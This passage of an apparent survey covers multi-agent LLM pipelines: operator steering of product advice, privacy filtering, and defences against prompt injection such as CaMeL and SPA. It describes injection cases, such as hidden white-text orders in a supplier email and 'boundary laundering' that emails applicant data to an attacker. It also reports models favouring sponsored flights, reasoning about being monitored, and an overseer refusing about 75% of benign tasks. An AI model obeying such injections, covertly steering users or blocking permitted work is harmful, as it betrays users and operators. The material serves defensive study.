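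A more mundane explanation is that the objective contains evidence about the products. If an operator asks an assistant to hide a product's drawbacks, the product presumably has some. That is a good reason to prefer the other product when the two are otherwise equal, and a model could make this inference without any tendency to resist manipulation.

The model may also have behaved well because Li's direct prompt described the setting as a test, "a controlled, fictional comparison study". The Superego's prompt contained no such line. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. It did so more than its predecessor on a set of evaluation tasks, and very rarely in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI found this by reading the model's written reasoning, but Li ran the model with reasoning switched off, so there is no such text to check.

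The two paths differed in several other ways. The mediated path used three calls and supplied a mood, and its intention came with words like "truthfulness" and "user autonomy". The direct prompt presented the objective as something private to pursue and conceal, while the Superego's prompt presented the same direction as "your current guiding intention", even though it came from someone else. Any of these differences could have changed the advice, and Li did not vary them one at a time.

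Evidence from other models suggests that the wording matters a great deal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants whose operator had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test with ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and two older OpenAI models, which did so 53.0% of the time. These models received the operator's preference directly, with no stage in between.

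The sponsorship prompt was much gentler than Li's objective, since it didn't ask for lies or false urgency. The models were also different, so the comparison can't settle whether direct exposure is safer, but it casts doubt on that as a general rule. The evidence is thin, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol reacted to the manipulative wording and would have gone along with a polite request more often.

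If so, an operator could steer users without three stages by writing "please draw attention to Lumen's real strengths" directly into the assistant's instructions. The pipeline produces this kind of cleaned-up instruction automatically, for any objective, and keeps the original order out of the context of the model that talks to the user. The final stage's logs would then look unobjectionable, and an investigator would need the earlier messages to find out what the operator had asked for.

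Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell to 1.0% in the first group and to zero in the second. A table works well when one option costs twice as much as the other. In an even trade-off like Li's, it would show a tie, which the assistant could still break in the operator's favour.

Li's experiment was narrow, covering one model in one month with one family of English prompts. The products were harmless and no human users took part, so the experiment shows nothing about dangerous requests or what people would buy. The model refused no calls on either path, so the pipeline did not get around a refusal. The scoring also has weaknesses, because whoever or whatever labelled the replies may have known the target.

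### An overseer that checks plans against the user's rules

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a similar name but a different function. Its "superego" agent inspects another agent's plan before the plan takes effect, and can allow it, block it, change it or ask the user what to do. The user picks sets of rules, such as a vegan diet or a company's code of ethics, and sets the strictness of each from 1 to 5. A basic set of safety rules applies to everybody.

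Li's Censor had far less power than the agent Watson and colleagues designed to enforce the user's rules. The Censor could translate a motivation but could not stop one or ask the user about it, and its instructions protected the operator's goal.

They tested the basic safety rules on AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6% of the harmful tasks by itself and 99.4% with the superego agent. At first, adding the superego agent also raised refusals of the benign tasks from about 5% to about 75%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the working agent, these refusals rose from 2.3% to 52.3%.

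Watson and colleagues then clarified the rules for Claude Sonnet 4. For example, they told the superego agent to assume that users are allowed to operate accounts they have access to. Refusals of benign tasks fell back to 2.27%, and refusals of harmful tasks were 96.6%, compared with 72.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. They made these changes after seeing which benign tasks the agent had refused and then retested on the same benchmark, so the final figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

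An informal trial by Watson and colleagues resembles Li's direct path. In a set of rules, they planted an instruction for the superego agent to override requests on a certain topic and have the working agent write a poem about trees. The superego agent complied at first but began to refuse after repeated attempts. They call this "intuitive suspicion", and it shows that a model that can read an odd instruction has at least a chance to reject it. The agent complied again when they edited the basic safety rules to permit such overrides, so its behaviour depended heavily on the surrounding text.

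An overseer of this kind would probably have let the Lumen recommendation through, because a plan to describe a course's real strengths and limits breaks no ordinary rule about honesty or harm. To block it, the user would need a rule against favouring products for undisclosed reasons, and the overseer would need access to the reason. The overseer would have to inspect the objective that went into the Id, not just the Superego's plan, because the Superego never received the reason.

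## Withholding private details from the agent that acts

The manager's reason for favouring Harrow should have reached somebody who could object to it. The employee's salary, in the same supplier file, should be kept from the final agent because the order doesn't depend on it. To withhold such details, a builder has to decide which ones count as private and what to pass on in their place.

### When a flow of information is appropriate

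Much of the work on this problem starts from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the setting the information came from. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a flow by five features: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which it passes. For example, an employee's salary can go from the employee to payroll in confidence without breaking workplace norms, but sending it to a carton supplier would break them. A list of forbidden words can't distinguish these two flows because they differ only in the recipient.

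*Data minimisation* is a simpler rule: pass on only what the task needs. The two rules can conflict. An agent seeking a discount from Harrow could use a confidential quote from Delmar, but Delmar gave that quote on the understanding that rivals would not see it. A filter that checks only whether the task needs a detail would let the quote through.

AirGapAgent (Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier design for limiting what an agent receives. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the intermediaries that protect conversations and other free text. Newer systems apply the same idea to screens, files and tool calls.

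### Four ways to handle a private detail

Suppose the salary is €48,000. A builder has four options.

| Choice | What the final agent reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Nothing | A later step may need the figure |
| Generalise it | "a mid-range salary" | The reader still learns something |
| Replace it with a placeholder | "[SALARY_1]" | Somebody must guard the list of real values |
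| Add a warning label | "€48,000 (private, do not share)" | The agent has the figure and may use it anyway |

Dropping the salary is clearly right for the carton email. The other three options are for details that a later step needs in some form.

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) compared several ways of withholding private details on 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent must finish a job without revealing certain secrets. With no protection, 13.7% of exact identifiers, such as names and email addresses, reached the agent's final action. Typed placeholders cut this to about 3%. Generalising the details only cut it to 12.9%, because the small language model that did the rewriting often left wording that still pointed to the specific person or thing. A fixed rule that sorts every salary into one of three bands would avoid this problem.

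Some tools instead replace real values with plausible false ones. This let through only 2.1% of identifiers, but the agent's average helpfulness fell from 2.42 to 1.69 on a scale of 0 to 3, because the agent acted on the false values. With the best placeholder system, helpfulness was 2.21. Unlike a label in brackets, a made-up salary of €51,000 gives the agent no sign that it is a stand-in.

### The salary as a placeholder

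Suppose the carton order also needs an internal form on which the finance department works out the cost of the employee's time. The salary must now reach finance and nobody else. A pipeline with placeholders could handle it like this:

1. **Replacement.** A program on the company's own computer finds "€48,000" in the file and writes "[SALARY_1]" in its place. It stores the pair in a mapping table that no model can read.
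2. **Planning.** The final agent reads "requester's salary: [SALARY_1]". It writes the supplier email and enters "[SALARY_1]" in the salary field of the form.
3. **Restoration.** When the agent submits the form, the program checks the destination and puts €48,000 back, because finance may receive salaries. The email tool has no such permission. If the agent copies the label into the email by mistake, Harrow reads "[SALARY_1]" and learns only that the file contained a salary.

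*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each distinct value its own numbered label, so that a model can distinguish an applicant from a referee when a file mentions several people. A plain "[REDACTED]" would hide that difference. The matching is literal, however, so a person's full name and first name get different numbers, and a model could treat them as two people.

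The time of restoration also matters. Ma and colleagues ran the same 200 tasks with real values restored either during planning or only at the authorised step. With early restoration, 51.0% of protected values were readable in the text the agent worked from, compared with 1.6% for late restoration. That gap follows almost by definition. What the agent wrote before the authorised step is a more informative measure, and it contained 4.8% of the identifiers with early restoration and 2.7% with late. The paper describes late restoration as lowering helpfulness by 0.11 points, but its table gives late restoration the higher score, 2.26 to 2.15. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results show no visible loss of helpfulness from waiting.

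A placeholder fails when the agent has to reason about the value. If the form asks whether the salary is above €50,000, the agent can't compare "[SALARY_1]" with a number, so the local program has to make the comparison and return a yes or no. The mapping table also becomes a target. In a test of the reference design, an attacker who read one session's whole table recovered every protected value in that session, and one with the master key recovered the values in all sessions.

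### Details that the filter misses

Replacing private details with placeholders protects only the details the filter finds. Yashwant and colleagues tested redaction tools on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching caught 88.9% of them but missed every referee's name, because an unknown name, unlike a phone number, has no recognisable format. Three tools that added a name-recognition model caught every detail. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds, which adds little to a typical model call of nine seconds.

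The perfect score is probably due in large part to the test, because the résumés all followed one layout and used only five referees' names. Two of the three tools used Presidio, Microsoft's redaction software. On 300 documents with more varied identifiers, Ma and colleagues found that Presidio left 52.2% of the identifiers readable. Their own best detector left 7.4%, but it also removed about a fifth of the harmless text, which a later stage might have needed. When they rewrote digits as words, so that a figure like "€48,000" would become "forty-eight thousand", this detector missed 28.2% of the values it had previously caught.

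### A warning label or a public-only message

Li and colleagues tested whether it is better to label a secret or leave it out. They used meeting transcripts from a benchmark called ConfAIde. In each, three people discuss ordinary business and a secret about a fourth person, such as a surprise party. The fourth person joins later. An AI system then writes a summary for everyone, which should include the business and leave out the secret.

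The pipeline divides this work among three agents. The *Extractor* lists the events in the transcript with their times, places and participants. The *Checker* decides which events are private. The *Executor* writes the summary. In one version, the Checker's message contains only the public events. In the other, it contains all the events and marks the private ones.

The table shows the percentage of summaries that revealed the secret, left out public information, or did at least one of these.

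| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 70B: leaked / omitted / either | GPT-4o: leaked / omitted / either |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.5 / 23.5 / 48.5 | 23.0 / 12.0 / 26.3 |
| One agent, told to work in steps | 3.0 / 27.5 / 29.5 | 2.0 / 32.5 / 34.0 |
| Three agents, private events marked | 24.0 / 23.5 / 42.0 | 5.0 / 20.0 / 24.5 |
| Three agents, public events only | 3.0 / 19.5 / 20.5 | 15.0 / 9.0 / 23.5 |
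| Marked, Executor without transcript | 13.0 / 23.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 10.0 / 17.5 |
| Public only, Executor without transcript | 9.0 / 26.0 / 32.0 | 15.0 / 8.5 / 23.0 |

Llama leaked far less with public-only messages, while GPT-4o leaked less with marked ones. A label is only an instruction, so it works only as well as the model follows it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well follow labels better. The standard errors on the combined scores are mostly between 6 and 8 points, so the differences among GPT-4o's three-agent versions could easily be due to chance.

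The name "public only" is misleading, because in that version the Executor still received the full transcript, including the secret. The Executor worked without the transcript only in the last two rows. When Llama's Executor lost the transcript, leaks under public-only messages rose from 3.0% to 9.0%. An Executor without the transcript can reveal only what the Checker passed on, so these leaks must come from secrets that the Checker mistook for public events. An Executor with the transcript can catch such a mistake by noticing that the group discussed the party before the fourth person arrived. Across the six models tested in the public-only version with the transcript, the Executor made between 18% and 41% of the successful removals. Withholding the source therefore also takes away the evidence that a later stage could use to correct the filter.

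A single agent told to work in steps leaked as little as any three-agent version, at 3.0% and 2.0%, but it did so by leaving out more of the public information. In this test, the extra agents mainly made the summary more complete. When public information was lost, the Extractor was the first stage to lose it in 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

The pipeline also helped on PrivacyLens, where it raised the share of GPT-4.1's actions that kept the secret from 71.2% to 89.7% with almost no loss of helpfulness. OpenAI's o3 kept more than 92% of secrets with three agents, but its helpfulness was below 1.6 out of 3, and a system can protect more secrets by doing less of the job.

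### Filtering a screen by need and sensitivity

An agent that operates a computer often receives an *accessibility tree*, a structured description of the screen that screen readers and similar software use. The tree lists every button, heading and piece of text, including things like a login code in a notification unrelated to the task. Minim, a system by Yu and colleagues, runs on the user's device and edits the tree before a remote agent receives it.

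A small trained model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. The sensitivity score s measures how harmful disclosure would be in general, and the necessity score n measures how much the current task needs the element. A fixed rule then applies:

- remove the element if n < 1;
- mask its value if n ≥ 1 and s ≥ 5;
- keep it if n ≥ 1 and s < 5.

Minim should remove the login code when the task is to reply to an email, but when the task is to log in, it should keep the code's field on the screen and mask the digits.

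The test used 662 combinations of a screen and a task from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, with invented secrets added. Minim's leak score was 0.101. To calculate this score, one takes every remaining element that the task doesn't need, multiplies its sensitivity by its length in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), adds up the results, and divides by the same sum for the unfiltered screen:

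leak = Σ(s · length) after filtering / Σ(s · length) before filtering.

Suppose a screen has three unneeded elements: a login code (sensitivity 10, length 3), a private notification (sensitivity 6, length 10) and a delivery address (sensitivity 5, length 2). Multiplying sensitivity by length gives 30, 60 and 10. If a filter removes the first two and misses the address, its leak score is 10/100, or 0.10. Minim's score of 0.101 means that about a tenth of the unneeded sensitive material remained, weighted by sensitivity and length, not that one task in ten leaked a secret. Minim suppressed more than 99.9% of the invented login codes, passwords and notifications, so most of what remained came from more ordinary items.

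Minim passed on only about 12% of the elements, whole or masked, but most of a web page's tree consists of layout containers and other clutter. The filtered trees kept 94.9% of the elements that the task needed most, including 99.3% of the buttons and fields among them. The share of important elements kept was lowest, at 91.6%, for tasks that involved reading. These figures come from comparing the filtered trees with labels, so they don't measure how often an agent could finish the task.

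Minim needs both scores. A filter that kept the least sensitive fifth of each screen retained only 4% of the important elements, because the elements a task needs are often sensitive. A filter that kept the most necessary fifth had a leak score of 0.203, twice Minim's.

The leak score cannot show whether masking is worthwhile, however, because it counts only elements that the task doesn't need. A password that the task needs adds nothing to the score, even if the remote agent reads it in full. When Yu and colleagues switched masking off and passed on the values the task needs, the score rose only from 0.1010 to 0.1014. A builder who cares about such passwords would have to measure their exposure separately.

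### Planning from a description of the files

Sometimes the remote agent doesn't need the text at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, let a cloud model plan work on private files that it never reads. PlanTwin's local software turns the files into a simplified model of the environment in four steps:

1. It identifies each file's type, its role and what the planner could use it for.
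2. It removes names, addresses, passwords and similar items.
3. It replaces exact values with broad categories, such as "recent" for a date.
4. It writes the result into a fixed form that has no room for free text.

In the supplier case, the planner's input might show that there are two recent supplier records, a restricted personnel record and a document containing an approval rule. The planner could then have the local software compare the suppliers and extract the rule, choosing these operations from a short list. A local gatekeeper program checks each request, runs it on the real files and cleans the result before returning it.

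The gatekeeper also keeps a disclosure budget for each file. Each field it reveals to the planner uses up part of this budget: 0.5 for the file's type, 2 for its specific role and 3 for a link to another file. When the budget runs out, the gatekeeper refuses to reveal more. Without a budget, a planner could ask many harmless questions and combine the answers.

The PlanTwin team tested its system on 60 tasks it had written. None of the sensitive items planted in the files appeared in the planner's view. The plan-quality score, which compares the operations in the plan with an expected list, fell from 0.843 when Kimi K2.5 read everything to 0.808 with PlanTwin. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell further, from 0.832 to 0.689. With ordinary redaction, Kimi scored 0.887, higher than with PlanTwin or full access, but 16.5% of the sensitive items stayed in view. In a separate test with a quarter of the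 normal disclosure budget, plan quality fell to 0.513.

Like most of the tests above, this one checks plans, not finished work. PlanTwin's approach suits tasks where the planner only decides the order of the steps. Choosing between Harrow and Delmar depends on details such as price and delivery terms, so the local software would have to do much of the judging.

### What a reader can infer from the rest

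A planner can also infer a fact that it is never told. PlanTwin tests this with a matching game in which an attacker reads a description of one file and tries to pick that file from 15 candidates. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. An attacker who knew only the file's type was right 33.5% of the time, and one who had every field in the description was right 94.1% of the time. The description contained no private text, but its combination of fields was nearly unique.

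Ma and colleagues asked a person to read filtered text and judge whether a sensitive fact could still be inferred. In a small sample of 102 items, the person judged that 100% of the facts could be inferred without protection, and between 24% and 53% with the filters tested. An AI judge given the same question agreed with the person barely more often than expected by chance. In another test, an attacker had to choose the removed value from four candidates of the same kind and was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. In the supplier file, a colleague might be able to estimate the missing salary quite closely from a job title, pay grade and city.

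The choice of which answer to return can reveal private information. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Which salary she receives can reveal whether Charlie earns more than that. *AgentCrypt* prevents this by letting only people with access to every input read the result.

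### Why leaks can build up over stages

In a longer pipeline, several stages may each have private information. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies a chain of N agents. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ and uses it, along with the previous agent's message, to write a message Oᵢ. The leak at stage i is I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ), the mutual information between that agent's message and its own secret. The leak from the whole pipeline is I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N), the mutual information between the final output and all the secrets together.

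Each stage can look safe even when the pipeline as a whole leaks private information. Suppose the first agent receives an employee's pay band, either upper or lower, and passes it on. The second agent also has a manager's pay band, and outputs only "they are in the same band". If all combinations are equally likely, this sentence reveals nothing about either person's band alone, but anyone who knows the manager's band can now infer the employee's. A check that tested only whether the second stage's output reveals the manager's band would find no leak. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the second stage adds no information about the employee's band and only combines the existing information with another secret.

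Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent and that stage i leaks at most εᵢ. They prove that the whole pipeline then leaks at most

Σ 2^(N−i) · εᵢ,

which comes to 31ε for five equal stages. They conclude that leaks can grow exponentially and that early stages matter most.

The doubling comes from the way they arrange the proof. Their assumptions also give a much lower ceiling. Let Gᵢ be the total that message Oᵢ reveals about the first i secrets. Then

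Gᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + Gᵢ₋₁.

The last step applies the data processing inequality again, with Sᵢ known. Adding the leaks from all stages gives a total of at most ε₁ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five equal stages. Under these assumptions, leaks can still add up, but an early leak counts no more than a late one.

Asif and Amiri also ran chains of two to five small models. On medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average leak per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, even though the fourth and fifth agents were assigned to remove private information and check compliance. Adding a penalty on leakage during training cut these figures to 0.06 and 0.14. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell by six points, from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five.

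These averages measure what each agent reveals about its own secret, not what the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets, so they don't test either ceiling. The secrets on the medical questions were also technical, such as numerical representations of an agent's private instructions. The experiment is a good reason to measure leakage again whenever a builder adds a stage, but it doesn't show how quickly leakage of salaries or names would grow.

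### The stage that must see everything

A filter has to read private details in order to remove them. Minim and PlanTwin filter with software on the user's side, so the remote model never receives the original text. In *1-2-3 Check*, the Extractor and Checker are language models that read the whole transcript. If a company runs all three of the pipeline's agents on an outside provider's model, the provider still receives the private details, even when the pipeline hides them from the person who shouldn't see them.

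A local filter avoids this problem, but it has to run on modest hardware. When PlanTwin replaced its fixed rules for describing files with a 2-billion-parameter local model, plan quality fell by 9 points on average. The model sometimes gave different files nearly identical descriptions. The fixed rules did better because file types are easy to recognise, but private remarks in a memo may be harder.

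Encryption can protect data from the agents that only pass it along. In AgentCrypt, a database tool encrypts each item before any agent handles it, and only a user with the right key can read it. In one example, an assistant confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends a manager the wrong person's encrypted salary. The manager has no key for that record and so can't read it. In 914 test scenarios, no private data leaked, and the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%. The guarantee covers only data tagged in advance with an access rule, so it suits a payroll database better than a salary mentioned in a memo.

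## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent that chooses actions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent will read. The agent then follows those instructions as though they came from its user.

In the supplier case, Harrow's quote could contain a line in white text asking the reader to forward Delmar's quote to Harrow. An agent with access to the email, the file and the mailbox could obey it. The attack works because the user's request and the email reach the model as one stream of text, and a model can't reliably follow instructions in one part while treating the rest only as data. A builder can train models to ignore such lines or add a detector for them, but an attacker needs only one wording that gets through. Withholding the text works better because an agent can't follow an instruction it never receives,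 which is also why withholding worked for the salary.

### Two models with separate jobs

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). It divides an assistant between two language models and a piece of ordinary software. The planner, which Willison calls the "privileged" model, takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The reader, which he calls "quarantined", handles the untrusted text and has no tools. The software, which he calls the controller, carries data between the two.

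Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then to have the reader summarise $VAR1. The controller pastes the email into the reader's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. The planner then tells the controller to display $VAR2. The planner refers to the email and the summary by these names and never receives the text of either.

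The variable names are necessary because summarising a hostile email doesn't make it safe. The email can instruct the reader to put the attack into the summary, so a pipeline is still open to injection if its first stage rewrites incoming mail and hands the new text to an agent with tools. Willison allows the planner to receive the reader's output in one case, when the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them.

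He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is awkward to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner removes the protection. The user still reads the summary, and a well-written one might persuade them to paste private data into a stranger's web page.

### CaMeL on one email request

Two years later, Google DeepMind found a more basic gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner lists the right steps without seeing the notes, but a hostile line in them can make the reader return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong address.

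DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), therefore keeps track of values as well as steps. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, it works like this:

1. **Planning.** The planner reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the reader extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
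2. **Extraction.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and gives it to the reader. The reader must answer in a fixed format, here an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit.
3. **Tracking.** The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which anybody could have written. These records are the "capabilities" of the name, and they can also list who may see a value.
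4. **Policy check.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies the rule for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is a known contact, the reminder goes. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

The last two steps use ordinary code and no language model, so clever wording in the email has no effect on them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to the design, explains that an injection reaching the reader can only change the value of a variable.

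The notation from the first section makes the guarantee exact. Let X be the user's request, E the untrusted email and P the planner's program. The planner never receives E, so

I(E;P|X) = 0.

The program depends on the request, not on the email. The email can still affect the values that the program passes to its tools and which of several prepared branches the interpreter follows, so the policy check has to cover both.

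### Security and completed tasks in re-tests

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel service and bank, with attacks planted in the data. DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support that claim for security, but in those tests CaMeL completed few of the tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a re-test of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. The system that *SecureClaw* introduces completed 59. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, report that their own system also completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, across a range of models and attack settings. Both teams were promoting their own designs and had little reason to tune CaMeL, so its developers could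 probably get it to complete more tasks.

Turning off CaMeL's policies is a poor way to recover the lost tasks, because the fixed program protects only the choice of steps, while the policies protect the steps' inputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a re-run in which, without policies, 138 of 141 attacks that altered a value succeeded against one model. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

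The policies block so many tasks because ordinary office work consists largely of acting on what other people send. Paying the amount on an invoice and replying to an address in an email both let an outsider's text determine what a tool does. In real use, the user could approve many of these actions. But people asked for approval every few minutes soon start to click "yes" without reading, a problem DeepMind's researchers acknowledge.

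A fixed program also doesn't protect the agent when the user asks it to follow instructions in a document. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and do what it says. In the re-run without policies, the planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file asked for, with a branch for each tool, and two attacks succeeded as a result. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the original CaMeL evaluation also had two successful attacks. In one, the agent made a payment that the user had told it to make based on a document, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside its scope. The other was counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the quotation matched the benchmark's test for a successful attack.

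A plain lie is harder to deal with. Suppose Harrow claims in its quote that its cartons hold 30 kg when they really hold 20. The reader correctly extracts "30", which is a number as the format requires, and no sensible policy forbids putting a supplier's own figure in a comparison. The employee then orders cartons that split. No arrangement of stages can detect the lie from the email alone, so the program would have to get the figure from a second source, such as a test certificate.

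### When a handoff turns data into an instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent, but large systems often have several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of agents can be open to attack even when CaMeL protects each one.

Their example has an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to other agents), a database agent and a notification agent. A user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarizing some job applicants' details. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator both keep the planted text in variables that their planners can't read. The orchestrator's program then inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details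 to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits the handoff message into an instruction in the sending planner's own words and a set of values, each with a record of where it came from. The next planner can refer to the values by name but can't read them.

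The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two matters because an attacker who knew about the gap in separate protection would target it, as the researchers did in the Slack example. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest of the five models. These figures are for CaMeL without its policies, so they leave out the larger drawback.

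The same gap exists in any staged pipeline whose handoff message mixes instructions with quoted material. If the editing stage in the supplier case writes "ask Harrow to confirm the following" and pastes part of Harrow's email, the final agent receives Harrow's words as part of its instructions.

### Numbers and choices in place of free text

A planner that never sees any data can't react to it. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, has to know which bug to fix, and the description may come from a stranger. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the agent that reads untrusted text can send the planner a few kinds of data that can't contain an instruction: whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance.

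They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the reader turns each product review into two numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each. In the calendar agent, the reader picks the proposed meeting times from a list of hourly slots. In the bug-fixing agent, the reader studies the bug report and sends the numbers of a code file and its suspect lines.

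| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 94.3% → 0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |

The restriction did not hurt performance in the first two cases because the planner needs little more than a time slot or a rating. A bug report explains what the program should have done, but the line numbers don't include that information. The planner had to guess the fault from the code, and it succeeded about 70% less often.

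This is safe because the message is too small to hold a sentence. A choice among 63 hourly slots in a week carries at most about 6 bits. Jacob and colleagues argue that whole numbers can't contain an instruction either. This is true of a single small number, but a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in character codes. The planner is unlikely to decode the list and then obey it, but a builder can rule this out by limiting the size of each number and the length of the list.

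Even short text fields can be risky. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent read function names of at most 30 characters from untrusted documentation. He doubts this is safe, because a name of that length can still read as a command.

Restricting a message's type does not ensure that its content is true. The median rating is reliable as long as most reviewers are honest, but someone who controls most of the reviews can determine the rating. Jacob and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent trades shares based on social media sentiment. Anyone could mislead it by posting enough complaints about a company.

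*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser version of the idea to general-purpose agents. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call, and the worker returns only values that fit a declared format. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main agent reads these values and can change its plan. On AgentDojo, the system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. Isolating the workers provided most of the protection, since only 2.19% of attacks succeeded without the system's other checks.

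AgentSys may avoid CaMeL's losses partly because its main agent has less text to read. Wen and colleagues found that undefended agents did much worse on long tasks than on short ones, and that injections were far more effective early in a task, when the agent would reread them at every later step. AgentSys seems a better choice than CaMeL for an assistant that sorts newsletters. An agent that can move money needs CaMeL's stricter design, because an attacker can make a thousand attempts at an attack that succeeds 0.78% of the time.

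### SPA: a local objective for each reading step

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) returns to the strict design and also limits the information the reader receives. The planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. When a step in the plan needs information from an untrusted document, the reader receives that document, a prompt for that step and the format of the answer. The reader has no tools and no memory of the plan.

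For the cartons, the step's prompt might be "find the unit price and the delivery date in this text". The prompt doesn't mention that the employee is comparing two suppliers or would pay more for quick delivery. If Harrow's email takes control of the reader, it can directly affect only that one answer, and the reader has no plan to reveal. The drawback is that the planner must anticipate which details matter. If Harrow's price applies only to orders above 50,000 cartons and the answer has no field for conditions, the answer will omit that minimum.

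SPA then checks the whole plan before running it. Every value has two labels, C for how confidential it is and I for its integrity, meaning how far the system trusts its source. A value made from several others takes the highest C and the lowest I among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. A value may go to a tool only if

C(value) ≤ C(tool) and I(value) ≥ I(tool),

where C(tool) is the most confidential material the tool may receive and I(tool) is the least trusted input it accepts. (The full system also allows labels that have no fixed order.) The first condition stops leaks, such as a salary going to a supplier. The second stops strangers' data from driving important actions.

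The labels also apply to decisions. Suppose the plan is to email Harrow if its price is lower and Delmar otherwise, and the employee supplied both addresses. The addresses are trusted, but the choice between them depends on prices from the suppliers' own emails, so SPA treats both branches as untrusted. If the email tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan without letting the planner try again, even though the plan is a reasonable way to buy cartons.

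On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with the label checks off and 29.0% with them on. The checks reduced the success rate of attacks from 0.4% to zero, a difference of four attacks out of 949. That is a small security gain for a large loss of completed tasks, but these attacks mostly tried to add new steps, which a fixed plan already prevents. Without such checks, attacks that target values can succeed, as 138 did in the CaMeL re-run.

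Girrens and Wang used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, for both planning and reading. A stronger planner would probably complete more tasks but not recover all 24 lost points, because the rule itself causes many of the rejections. Girrens and Wang suggest giving each field of a document its own label, or raising a value's integrity after it passes a specific check. In the carton case, a program could confirm that both prices fall in a normal range and then let the comparison proceed.

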